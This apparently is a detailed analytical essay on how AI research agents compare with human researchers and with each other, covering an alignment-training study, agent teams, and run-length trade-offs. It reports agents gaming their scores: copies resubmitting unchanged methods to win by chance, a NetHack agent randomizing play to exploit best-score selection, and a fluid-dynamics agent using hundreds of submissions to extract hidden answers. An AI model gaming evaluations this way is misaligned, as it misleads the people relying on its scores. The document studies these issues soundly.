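Anthropic announced that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The best method from the main run closed 82% of the gap and the best human idea closed 68%, so Anthropic describes Claude's method as 20% better.

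Someone who needed a fix for deception would use the best of the six ideas, so 68% is a fairer human figure than the 20% average. That average implies a total of 120 points across the six ideas. Two ideas, at 68% and 51%, account for 119 of those points, so the other four apparently achieved almost nothing.

The best human idea and the best AI method both train a small model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. Before this training, the model may answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but name another city if the user offers a tip for a more welcome answer. Claude's version added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

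Some of Claude's 14-point lead may be luck. The 82% is the highest of 163 scores, each with some random error, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. The monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the copy had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

The lead may also matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues audited several of the deception methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model makes up difficult situations for another and then rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 7.5, while a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. So the trials that raised the test score from the middle of the leaderboard to the top did not make the model more honest in the audit. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, but Chen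 and colleagues audited only four methods for each fault and treat the finding as an open question.

### What a score is worth during the eight hours

A person with no access to scores has to guess how strongly to train the model. The researcher with the best deception idea called the proposed settings "starting values to tune" and explained how to weaken the change if the model lost other abilities. The agents, however, could try a setting and see the result.

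The scoring rules make it hard to succeed on a first attempt, because a single test that is hard to improve on, or slightly too much training, can reduce a score to zero. At least ten of the 30 human ideas officially scored zero, including the one for power seeking, which had closed 23% of the gap. The researcher might have rescued it with one more trial and gentler training. Many of the agents' methods also failed the capability check, but the agents learned of the failures and tried other methods.

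The agents may also have learned how much damage would pass the check. Most drops of less than about 11 points pass it. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Feedback doesn't explain every result. On reward hacking, the agents' first method scored above zero before any copy had seen a score, while all five human ideas scored zero.

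Chen and colleagues also count the agents' hours from the team's first idea, which leaves out the survey of published research. The human researchers' eight hours had to include their reading.

### The seven faults under the four rules

| Rule | People | AI side | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-run, 8 h | one idea | one agent for 8 h | unknown |
| Same-clock, 8 h | best of one to seven ideas | five agents for 8 h | AI on five faults, people on two |
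| Equal-hours | best of one to seven ideas | five agents for 1.6 to 11.2 h | people on three, AI on two, two about even |
| Equal-cost | best of one to seven ideas | as many agent-hours as the wages buy | AI on all seven |

Under same-clock matching, the people are still ahead on deception and jailbreaks after eight hours. The agents lead narrowly on sycophancy, where they passed the best human idea after 7.4 hours. If the survey and the first method added more than 36 minutes to that time, the people would be ahead on sycophancy too.

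The agents needed 223 agent-hours to surpass ideas that had taken people at most 240 person-hours, so the two sides were about equally productive per hour, which the headline figures don't show. With hours matched, people are ahead on jailbreaks, sycophancy and power seeking (if their failed capability check is ignored), and agents are ahead on prompt injection and reward hacking. Deception is almost even, and both sides would still be at zero on social bias. If the researchers used less than their full eight hours, the comparison would favour them more. On the other hand, the agents spent many of their hours waiting for training to finish, and the human total leaves out the work of implementing the ideas.

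The agents did better than the people on every fault and cost much less. At $150 an hour, the 240 person-hours cost $36,000 in wages. The 223 agent-hours cost about $900 in model fees. They would cost about $4,900 at the $22 per agent-hour that Anthropic reported for its April study, a rate that included model training.

One-run matching would require the score of a single agent working alone for eight hours. The closest evidence is a run on sycophancy in which the five copies couldn't see one another's results. After 150 methods, about 30 per copy, the best method had closed 17.1% of the gap. The best method closed 23.3% when the copies shared a forum, and the best human idea closed 12%. The researchers ran the versions with and without the forum only once each, and repeated runs of a single setup have differed by more than six points, so the forum's benefit is uncertain. Thirty methods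 would also have taken each copy much longer than eight hours.

### Human ideas as a starting point

Chen and colleagues tested whether the human ideas would do better if agents could revise them, since the people's main handicap may have been that they couldn't revise. They started 30 new runs, each from one of the 30 human ideas, and another 30 on the same faults with no human idea. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully before improving it, and they could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas, which had cost up to $1,200 each in wages, gave the agents no measurable advantage.

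The study also tested whether giving the copies different ideas would help. On jailbreaks, it compared seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five copies shared one human idea, and seven whose copies each received a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This contrasts with the April study, where the team with a different hint for each copy did much better. In the jailbreak test, the variety didn't last. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits on the April study's entropy measure and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The copies could see which method was leading and mostly worked on variations of it.

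Human ideas may still be useful to the agents despite this result. All the runs began with a survey of published research, so even the agents without a human starting point built on earlier work by people. As Chen and colleagues point out, the test shows only whether it helps for a person to choose the first direction. The 30 ideas were also untested first drafts, and they might have been more useful if their authors had improved them over several trials.

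### What a direct comparison would need

Chen and colleagues treat the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor". They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make the limitation clearer in the abstract of a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by calling the human methods "one-shot". They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas.

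A direct comparison would give people the same number of scored trials as the agents. In eight hours, five agents test at least 25 methods. Five people could share 25 trials over the same eight hours, with five chips, the same scoring program and a shared forum. Each person would have about an hour and a half per trial, including the half-hour of training, which is tight for someone who must also write the code. Their wages for all seven faults would come to $42,000, not much more than the cost of the 30 untested ideas, which was at most $36,000.

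An easier alternative is to compare the human ideas with the first proposal from each of the five copies, made before it has seen any scores. This would show who has the better first idea, but not who improves faster.

In one of the study's comparisons, the people could test and revise their work. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The number of person-hours spent on that training is unknown, and the training also had to address many other problems, while Claude Sonnet 5 could aim directly at the audit score.

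## One hundred agents on the same task, alone or in teams

Anthropic fixed the number of copies in its two studies, at nine and then at five, so neither study shows what a tenth or a hundredth copy would have added. Wang and colleagues, who supplied the formula for best-of-k, measured the effect of adding copies by running about a hundred copies of one small model on each of 12 tasks. No people took part, but the results still matter for comparisons with people because they show how fast the AI side's score rises with the number of copies when time is fixed.

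### Twelve tasks and a shared forum

A program can score any attempt at each of the 12 tasks. Three require fast programs for graphics chips, one to compute an attention layer (part of a language model), one to generate text and one to recognise images. In others, agents fill gaps in a computer-checked mathematical proof, trace groundwater pollution to its source, design a stiff beam from limited material or attack a web browser. Five of the tasks come from *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a collection of 134 long tasks. ByteDance recorded an average of 57 hours of expert effort per task across the collection, so a person who stopped after 12 hours would often be far from finished.

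Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on their own chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task, and the software restarted any agent that stopped early. Agents could check their scores as they worked on most tasks, but on two the judge graded only the final file.

Each task had about 100 independent runs by single agents and ten or eleven teams of ten agents. Team members had separate workspaces but shared a forum, where they could post a note, list the titles or read a post in full. The software attached the author's best score at the time to each post. Members had no assigned roles and could ignore the forum. A team's score was the best submission by any member. One team and ten lone agents used the same clock time and the same 120 agent-hours.

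### How soon extra copies stop helping

The best of 100 lone agents scored well above the average agent. Depending on the task, the best of 50 achieved 81% to 100% of that gain, and the best of 20 achieved 60% to 94%. Going from 50 agents to 100 doubles the agent-hours but adds at most a fifth of the gain.

| Task | One agent, average | Best of 10 agents | One team of ten, average | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams |
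|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity survey | 9.5 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph classification | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Ad placement | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Computer-checked proof | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Balancing load across chips | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Choosing examples to label | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
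| Browser attack | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Attention program | 7.3 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Text-generation program | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Image-recognition program | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Beam design | 7.8 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 11.7 |

With 100 agents on each side, teams of ten beat lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the teams' lead was 10% with ten agents and 27% with 100. Much of that lead comes from the proof task, where the best team closed nearly three times as many gaps as the best lone agent. Without the proof task, the average leads fall to about 3% and 12%.

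On four tasks (the proof, the beam, and the attention and image-recognition programs), an average team of ten outscored the best of 100 lone agents while using a tenth of the agent-hours. Extra attempts can't explain that, so the members must have gained from what they told each other. They mostly shared what they had tried and how it scored. In one run on groundwater pollution, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best answer within ten minutes. Teams did worse on the text-generation program, where almost every attempt failed and there was little to share.

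### One team of a hundred, and teams with a manager

On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents, it scored 8% to 30% lower than the best of ten teams of ten. On two of those tasks, it also scored lower than the best of 100 agents working alone. The researchers think the copying that helps a small team pulls a large one towards a single solution.

The evidence on large teams is thin, with only seven scored runs of 100-member teams. The forum for those teams listed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while members of small teams saw every title. Ten was also not always the best team size. Two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100 on graph classification, and when only 20 or 30 agents were available, teams of two to six did better on several tasks.

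Managers made teams worse in a separate test, where one agent assigned work to nine others that could communicate only with it. On all three tasks with usable results, these teams scored below both the forum teams and the lone agents at every budget. On groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for instructions, and a discovery reached the others only if the manager passed it on.

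A supervisor may do less harm in a system like ARTEMIS, whose sub-agents needed one another's findings less. A more capable model might also manage better than Qwen3.8-27B did.

### Why the curve flattens

A short calculation explains both the flattening and the success of small teams. Suppose that the scores of single runs follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores spread. The chance that a run lands more than u standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2). The best of N runs should lie near the level that one run in N exceeds. Setting e^(−u²/2) equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N), so

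expected best of N runs ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N).

A team of k agents produces one result but costs k agents, so B agents make B/k teams. Writing μₖ and σₖ for the mean and spread of team scores,

expected best ≈ μₖ + σₖ√(2 ln(B/k)).

If all the agents join one team, B/k is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so only the mean is left. If they all work alone, the second term is as large as it can be for a given spread, but the mean is low. Ten teams of ten have a higher mean than lone agents and still provide ten draws.

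The square-root formula is convenient but overestimates the multiplier of σ. It gives 2.15 for ten runs and 3.03 for a hundred, while the exact values are 1.54 and 2.51. Doubling from 100 to 200 runs adds only 0.24 standard deviations.

On graph classification, agents must label the points of a network, with a maximum score of 100. Lone agents average 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten average 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. Using the exact multipliers:

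- 100 lone agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 (measured: 81.5)
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 (measured: 95.1)

Taking the best of a hundred lone agents adds 29.6 points, while taking the best of ten teams adds 13.1. Teams gain 16.5 points less from this selection but start 26.9 points higher.

The calculation predicts the winner correctly on 9 of the 12 tasks. It fails where scores are far from a bell curve, usually by overestimating lone agents. On ad placement, a few very bad runs widen the spread to 17.9, so the formula predicts a best score of about 107, although the maximum is 100 and the best of 100 agents scored 77.3. Scores for the attention program look closer to normal but cluster just below 12. The formula doesn't account for that ceiling and predicts 15.5 for lone agents, so it puts the teams' lead at 0.8%, while the measured lead was 40%.

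### How many copies it takes to match a person

The same formula can estimate how many copies would match a human score h. First calculate z = (h − μ)/σ, the person's lead over the average run in standard deviations. Then find p, the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, from a table or spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues give a close approximation for the exact multiplier, which rearranges to

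copies needed ≈ (0.375 + 0.25p)/(1 − p).

Suppose a person works on graph classification for 12 hours and scores 75. She beats the average agent by 22.9 points, so z = 1.94, p = 0.974 and the AI side needs about 24 lone copies to match her. The true number is probably a little higher, since the best of 50 agents scored 76.8, below the calculated 78.6.

With 24 copies, the expected best score equals hers, so the AI side has only about an even chance of beating her. A 90% chance would take about 87 copies.

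At METR's $150 an hour, her 12 hours cost $1,800. An agent's 12 hours cost $18.16, its share of the chips that ran the model. The four rules then give these results:

| Rule | AI side | AI score | Person (invented) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-run and equal-hours, 12 h | one agent | 52.1 | 75 | person |
| Same-clock, k = 10 | best of ten lone agents | 69.1 | 75 | person |
| Same-clock, k = 10 | one team of ten | 79.0 | 75 | AI |
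| Same-clock, k = 50 | best of 50 lone agents | 76.8 | 75 | AI |
| Equal-cost, $1,800 | best of nine teams of ten | 90 to 95 | 75 | AI |

Ten agents working separately lose to the human, but they beat her if they share a forum. Anyone reporting an equal-time comparison should therefore state whether the agents could communicate.

The estimate depends heavily on the spread. If the agents' average stayed at 52.1 but their spread halved to 5.9, matching her would take about 12,000 copies instead of 24. Running extra copies is a good way to match a person only when some runs already come close to her score.

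The earlier PaperBench estimate for o1 assumed that every tripling of the number of runs adds the same gain. If the scores follow a bell curve instead, each tripling adds less than the one before. Eighteen runs would then reach about 32% rather than 35%, and matching the people's 41.4% would take about a thousand runs rather than 65. Both bell-curve figures are rough because the spread is estimated from only three runs per paper, but they make the human lead look safer than the earlier estimate did.

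### GPT-5.6 Sol for the same money

A model with high, steady scores gains little from extra copies. On graph classification, one run of OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0, and the best of five runs scored 84.6. Taking the best of ten Qwen agents working alone, instead of using just one, added 17 points.

Wang and colleagues compared the two models on the eight tasks with at least five GPT-5.6 Sol runs, matching five Sol runs against as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy. The Qwen teams scored higher on four tasks and lower on four. On the proof task, eight Qwen teams beat five Sol agents by 52.0 to 47.9, though a single Sol agent beat a single team. Four teams beat five Sol agents on the gravity survey by 29.0 to 19.7, and three teams beat them on graph classification by 86.9 to 84.6. Sol, the larger model, stayed ahead on groundwater pollution, ad placement, load balancing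 and the attention program.

The number of tasks each model won depends on how Wang and colleagues priced Qwen, the smaller model. They charged GPT-5.6 Sol by the token and Qwen by its share of the chips. When they charged both by the token, Qwen won on six of the eight tasks. Matching the models by agent-hours would favour Sol, because on the proof task the eight teams worked 960 agent-hours and the five Sol agents worked 60.

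Teams also help less when the task is easy for the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B, teams led at every budget on three of eight tasks and tied on three. Lone agents led by about a point on the proof, and they led on the browser attack until both reached the maximum score.

### What the scorer has to get right

In these experiments, the score determines the winner at the end, and team members use it during the run to judge which discoveries are worth copying. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, use a simple model to explain why copying helps. Suppose a task takes two improvements, one after the other. One agent would need one hour for the first and five hours for the second, and another would need four hours for the first and two for the second. Working alone, each finishes after six hours. If they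 share each improvement as soon as either finds it, they finish after three.

In Park and colleagues' one comparison with human work, the AI copies beat the human program only when they shared their work. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, working either independently or as a team, spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, which had to stay at least 99.4% accurate. The smallest program from the independent copies took up 3,160 bytes, and the team's took up 1,957. The best human solution that Park and colleagues knew of took up 2,461 bytes. The human and AI programs weren't made under matched conditions, though. Park and colleagues produced the human one by compressing an existing open-source design, and they don't say how long its author had worked on it.

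The agents in that test could measure their progress at any time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the feedback is often incomplete, sharing didn't help. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%. The test was small, and the independent pair had two results graded while the team had only one. On Wang and colleagues' two tasks without a running score, with 100 agents, teams led by 9% on one and trailed by 2% on the other.

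A scorer that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits what extra copies can achieve. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that pass a basic set of tests but fail a stricter one. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct and another 10% are wrong but pass the basic tests. One in three passing programs is then wrong, however many copies run. A model that is right three times in four on its first attempt would therefore be more reliable than any number of these copies. When they penalized wrong answers, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten for the models of 2024.

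Agents can also learn to raise their scores without getting better at the task. While building *EdgeBench*, ByteDance found that an agent playing the game NetHack had made its play more random because a single lucky game could set its best score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. On a fluid-dynamics task, an agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best real physics model scored 0.165. ByteDance revised or removed such tasks, but a hundred copies have a hundred times as many chances as one agent to find any remaining flaw.

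Even a legitimate score can give agents feedback they would not get in real work. In the groundwater task, the answer is nine numbers, and an agent may submit a new set every two minutes, up to 360 times in 12 hours. Wang and colleagues describe a team that spent hours adjusting these numbers step by step to raise its score. A hydrologist looking for a real source of pollution has no such score to show whether her latest guess was slightly better.

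Some jobs also require combining several people's work. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) describes a shop's program that fails to apply a discount. One agent fixes the pricing code and another fixes the checkout code. Either change works by itself, but together they apply the discount twice. Best-of-k scores can't predict how well k copies would do on a job like this, because they count only the best single result.

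## One long run or several short ones for the same total hours

Equal-hours matching fixes the AI's total hours, but the evaluator still has to decide how to divide them. Replacing one eight-hour run with the best of four two-hour runs is like replacing one person's full day of work with the best result from four people who had two hours each, which few evaluators would accept.

Three experiments from late 2026 compared such divisions, using AI runs on both sides. They disagree.

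### Three experiments and three answers

Cole and colleagues ran the largest experiment, on five *OWE-Bench* tasks. Agents designed concrete buildings, designed an electric aircraft, rearranged a program so that it loads less memory at start-up, filled cloud gaps in satellite images, and trained a small language model to handle longer texts. The time limit was eight hours for the aircraft and training tasks and four hours for the others. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each did every task both in one run with the full limit and in two independent runs with half the limit each. From each pair of half-length runs, the researchers kept the one that scored better on the practice cases supplied with the task. Final scores came from hidden cases, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is the estimated best attainable one. The researchers repeated this comparison 48 times for each task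 and model, for a total of 1,440 runs.

The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the run chosen from two half-length ones, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 7.2. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length one, and choosing between two reduced that gap by 4.0 points. Choosing in hindsight, using the hidden cases, would still have left the short runs 3.4 points behind. The long run led by 13 points on the training task, 8 on the aircraft and 7 on the buildings, but by less than one point on the other two tasks. On those two, the hindsight choice would have put the short runs slightly ahead.

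Wang and colleagues found the opposite on graph classification, using the much smaller model Qwen3.8-27B. Across 101 lone runs, the average best score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. The better of two six-hour agents averaged 57.6, so splitting the twelve hours gained 4.9 points. Two agents that shared a forum for six hours did no better, at 57.4. However, Wang and colleagues had planned all of these runs for twelve hours and warn that an agent told it had only six might have paced itself differently.

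*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that whether one long run or several short ones did better depended on the task and the model. In its 25 tasks, agents try to improve the software that trains and runs AI models. Operator tasks cover a single computation or data transfer and have a 12-hour limit. Module tasks cover one component, system tasks cover a complete program, and both have a 24-hour limit. The paper tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on two tasks of each kind, with the same total chip-hours divided into one full-length run, two half-length runs or four quarter-length runs.

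| Experiment | Long run | Short runs | How the researchers chose | Short runs compared with the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues, five tasks | 4 or 8 h | two of half the length | practice score | 5.7 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues, one task | 12 h | two of 6 h | final score | 4.9 points higher |
| Hu and colleagues, operators | 12 h | four of 3 h | final score | 2.6% higher |
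| Hu and colleagues, modules | 24 h | four of 6 h | final score | 3.1% lower |
| Hu and colleagues, systems | 24 h | four of 6 h | final score | 22.7% lower |

Hu and colleagues tried each arrangement only once per task and model and give no intervals, so the small differences on operators and modules could be luck. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on both operator tasks and one module task. On the operator tasks, Claude's short runs must have beaten its long ones by more than 5% on average, because the short runs' combined score across both models was 102.6% of the long runs' score.

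How the AI's hours are divided can decide whether it beats a person. A person who scored 55 on graph classification in twelve hours would beat one twelve-hour agent but lose to the better of two six-hour agents. The reverse can happen on the five *OWE-Bench* tasks. Full-length runs averaged 52 on the tasks' own scales and the chosen half-length runs averaged 47, so a person who scored 50 would lose to one long run but beat two short ones. Picking the division after seeing the scores gives the AI side a further advantage, much like picking its best run. It is fairer to fix the division in advance or report results for several divisions.

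### What the second half of a run is worth

Splitting a run in two replaces its second half with a second attempt. When the better of the two runs was always chosen, the second attempt added a similar amount in both tests that report points, 6.3 on *OWE-Bench* (9.7 minus 3.4) and 5.6 on graph classification (57.6 minus 52.0). The second half of a single run added 9.7 points on *OWE-Bench* but only 0.7 on graph classification. The two tests therefore disagree mostly because the returns from a longer run fall at different rates.

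If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two runs beats the average run by 0.56 standard deviations on average, so one long run does better only if the extra hours raise the average score by more than that. The six-hour Qwen scores had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so the threshold is 5.9 points.

Cole and colleagues also ran six models on all 26 tasks at several time limits, so the same comparison can be made roughly for each model. The table below shows what each model gained when its time limit doubled from half to full, and an estimate of what a second run would have added. The estimate starts from the gain each model made with the best of eight runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two gives about 40% of that gain. The last column assumes that choosing the better run by practice score gives 52% of the gain from a perfect choice.

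| Model | Half limit | Full limit | Gain from doubling the limit | Gain from a second run, perfect choice | Gain from a second run, practice scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.6 | 44.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.2 | 41.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.6 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
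| GLM-5.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

With practice scores as the selector, the long run scores higher for all six models, but by less than a point for the last three. With a perfect selector, splitting would score higher for those three and make no difference for Astra. The long run would be better for the two Claude models with either selector. These are estimates, and the spread of scores at the half limit may differ from the spread at the full limit. For Opus and Sol together, though, the estimate of 6.5 points for a perfect choice is close to the 6.3 measured in the split test. Halving the limit lowered Sol's score by about 8 points on the five split-test tasks but only 4 across the whole benchmark, so those five tasks may overstate the benefit of long runs for Sol.

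The two weakest models in the table gained little from more time, so the strength of the model matters. Qwen's flat second half fits that pattern. Strength can't explain the results from *Infrathon*, where only Claude, the model with the higher final scores, sometimes did better with short runs. On *OWE-Bench*, by contrast, the Claude models gained the most from longer time limits. Hu and colleagues' single trials are too few to show whether this difference came from the tasks or from chance.

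Returns eventually fall, even for strong models. On the building and start-up tasks, a full-length run gained about 9 points in its second quarter and 2 in its last. Cole and colleagues then gave the finished work to a new run of the same model for one more hour, without the earlier run's notes. The extra hour added half a point (interval −1.0 to 2.0).

However, a run can still improve after a long flat stretch. In 51 of the 150 main runs on *Infrathon*, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its budget without one, and in 29 of those 51 the improvement was more than 1%. One agent's score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

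### Work that has to be built up in order

That score came from a task in which agents compress the data a video-generating model keeps about earlier frames. Claude Opus 5.5 had 24 hours for the same task, and its submissions show why some work suffers when it is split into shorter runs. Its sixth submission stored each number in four bits and scored 5.80, below the 6.82 scored by a human-designed program. The seventh grouped similar data and encoded the remaining differences compactly, which raised the score to 14.07. Coarser rounding raised it to 17.66, and a better rounding method raised it to 21.90. Further refinements brought the score to 28.45 by the 22nd submission.

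The later steps refined the design that the seventh submission had introduced. Had Claude stopped at the eighth submission, it would have scored 17.66, and three other copies at the same stage could not have added their progress to its own. Best-of-four would have returned the best of four half-developed programs. (Hu and colleagues did not run their split test on this task.)

This may be why short runs did so badly on whole systems, where an agent often has to fix one bottleneck before it can find the next. Training a language model is a simpler case, because a training job that needs five hours doesn't fit into a four-hour run, however many runs there are. On *OWE-Bench*, the training task lost the most from halving.

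The timing of progress on *Infrathon* only partly supports this explanation. The median run on system tasks needed 41% of its budget to reach 90% of its final score, compared with 25% on operator tasks and 12% on module tasks. Module tasks should therefore have suited short runs best, but short runs did slightly worse on them than on operator tasks. Two tasks of each kind are too few to show why.

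The long run can also be behind for hours before it wins. In four of the 12 comparisons, the short runs led when they ended, and the long run overtook them later. On one module task, both models' 24-hour runs were behind the better of two 12-hour runs at hour 12 and passed it within the next two hours.

Four six-hour runs use the same total hours as one 24-hour run, but they finish in six hours if run in parallel. On the module tasks, they reached 97% of the long run's score. Someone with a deadline that evening might prefer the short runs, even though the long run eventually does better. Under same-clock matching, there is no need to choose, because the AI side can have four full-length runs.

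### How much of the gain a practice score keeps

Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues chose the best run by the same score that counted as the result. Agents could see that score while they worked, so they could have used it to choose a run themselves. Cole and colleagues chose by practice cases and graded on hidden ones, which makes selection harder. A perfect choice would have recovered 2.3 of the 5.7 points by which the short runs lost. In the split test, the run with the better practice score also did better on hidden cases in 69% of pairs. On the satellite task, the practice score predicted the better run no better than chance.

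The same method recovered about half of the possible gain with eight full-length attempts to choose from. Across 21 tasks and 14 models, a random attempt scored 25.8 on the hidden cases, the attempt with the best practice score got 32.2, and the best of the eight got 38.0. The share of the gain recovered ranged from 71% in physical engineering and machine learning to 34% in software. In software, one attempt in seven passed every practice check and then scored zero on the hidden cases, so a high practice score was often misleading.

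Cole and colleagues made these choices after the runs had ended. An agent could follow the same rule on tasks where it can compute its practice score, but it can't on the aircraft task, because it has no access to the simulator that grades the design. The researchers also asked each model to read the records of its own runs and forecast their hidden scores. Choosing by these forecasts recovered 41% of the possible gain, compared with 50% when choosing by practice scores on the same attempts.

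Agents were better at choosing among versions within a single run. On average, the version they submitted scored less than 2 points below the best one they had made. The aircraft task was again harder, and some agents there kept working after they had made their best design and submitted a worse one.

### A deadline that nobody reaches

Two half-length runs also differ from one full-length run because the agent is told its time limit and plans for it. On the aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours instead of four (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7), even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours and no run reached its limit. These are the Opus runs from the split test, so they help explain that test's result but are not independent evidence for it.

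Opus had twelve test flights and used them more slowly when the time limit was longer. It made the twelfth flight after a median of 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit and 51 minutes under the four-hour limit. It then submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes later, often with hours left. In one run it wrote that it had "about three hours left but no flight tests remaining". On average, it worked for about two and a half hours under the eight-hour limit and a little over one hour under the four-hour limit.

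When Cole and colleagues raised the limit to sixteen hours, Opus worked for 8.9 hours and gained another 10.8 points, with a wide interval of 2.1 to 19.3. In a separate storm-surge forecasting test, Opus scored 7.1 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit. It worked for 3.4 hours instead of 2.3, and 40 of the 48 runs with the longer limit finished within four hours.

GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen. Sol used nearly all of its time in most runs under either limit. Since Sol also did better with one long run, early stopping can't fully explain why long runs did better.

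"The AI had eight hours" could therefore mean that Opus worked for two and a half hours, GLM-5.3 for 1.6 or Sol for nearly eight. A report should state both the limit, because the agent might have planned differently under another one, and the hours used, because equal-hours matching depends on them. For a person's eight hours on the aircraft task, the AI side gets one Opus run if the evaluator counts hours allowed, or three if the evaluator counts hours used.

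Hu and colleagues kept the two figures close together by prompting agents to continue whenever they tried to stop early. In three runs they describe, agents that had declared the job finished went on to improve their scores by 7%, 14% and 25%.

Deadlines also affect how to read Wang and colleagues' six-hour scores, which came from runs planned for twelve hours. On the building and start-up tasks, Cole and colleagues found that a half-length run scored about the same as a full-length run at its halfway point, so using half-time scores would have been a fair shortcut. On the aircraft task, the shortcut would have been badly misleading, because most of the eight-hour runs had already finished by hour four, with scores well above those of runs that had been told they had four hours. To find out whether the shortcut was fair on graph classification, Wang and colleagues would need to run agents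 that know they have only six hours.

### The leading model depends on the hour

The length of the runs can also change which model is best. Across all of *OWE-Bench*, with a sixteenth of the time limit (half an hour on a typical task), GPT-6 Astra scored 21.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 14.3. With a quarter of the limit, Fable was slightly ahead, at 34.1 to 32.3, and with the full limit it led by more than ten points. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.1 Sol by almost eleven points with a quarter of the limit but matched it with the full limit.

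Each doubling of the time limit added roughly 5 points for the two GPT models at every limit. For the Claude models, it added about 2 points at the shortest limits and 10 at the longest. This is partly because the GPT models more often left long commands running in the background and kept working, while the Claude models spent about half their time at the longer limits waiting for commands to finish.

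On *Infrathon*, Hu and colleagues ranked six models on every task and converted each model's average rank to a score from 0 to 100. After a quarter of the budget, Astra led Opus 5.5 by 84.0 to 79.2. By halfway, Opus 5.5 led by 89.6 to 80.0, and its lead had grown further by the end. On three of the 25 tasks, the model leading at halfway did not finish first. The early rankings come from runs planned for the full budget, so they might have been different if the models had been told they had less time.

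An evaluator comparing a person with the best available AI would therefore choose Astra for a half-hour engineering task and Fable for an eight-hour one. But if the evaluator splits the eight hours into sixteen half-hour runs, Fable's lead on a single eight-hour run is no longer a reason to choose it.

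## Speeding up NanoGPT when people and agents have the same money

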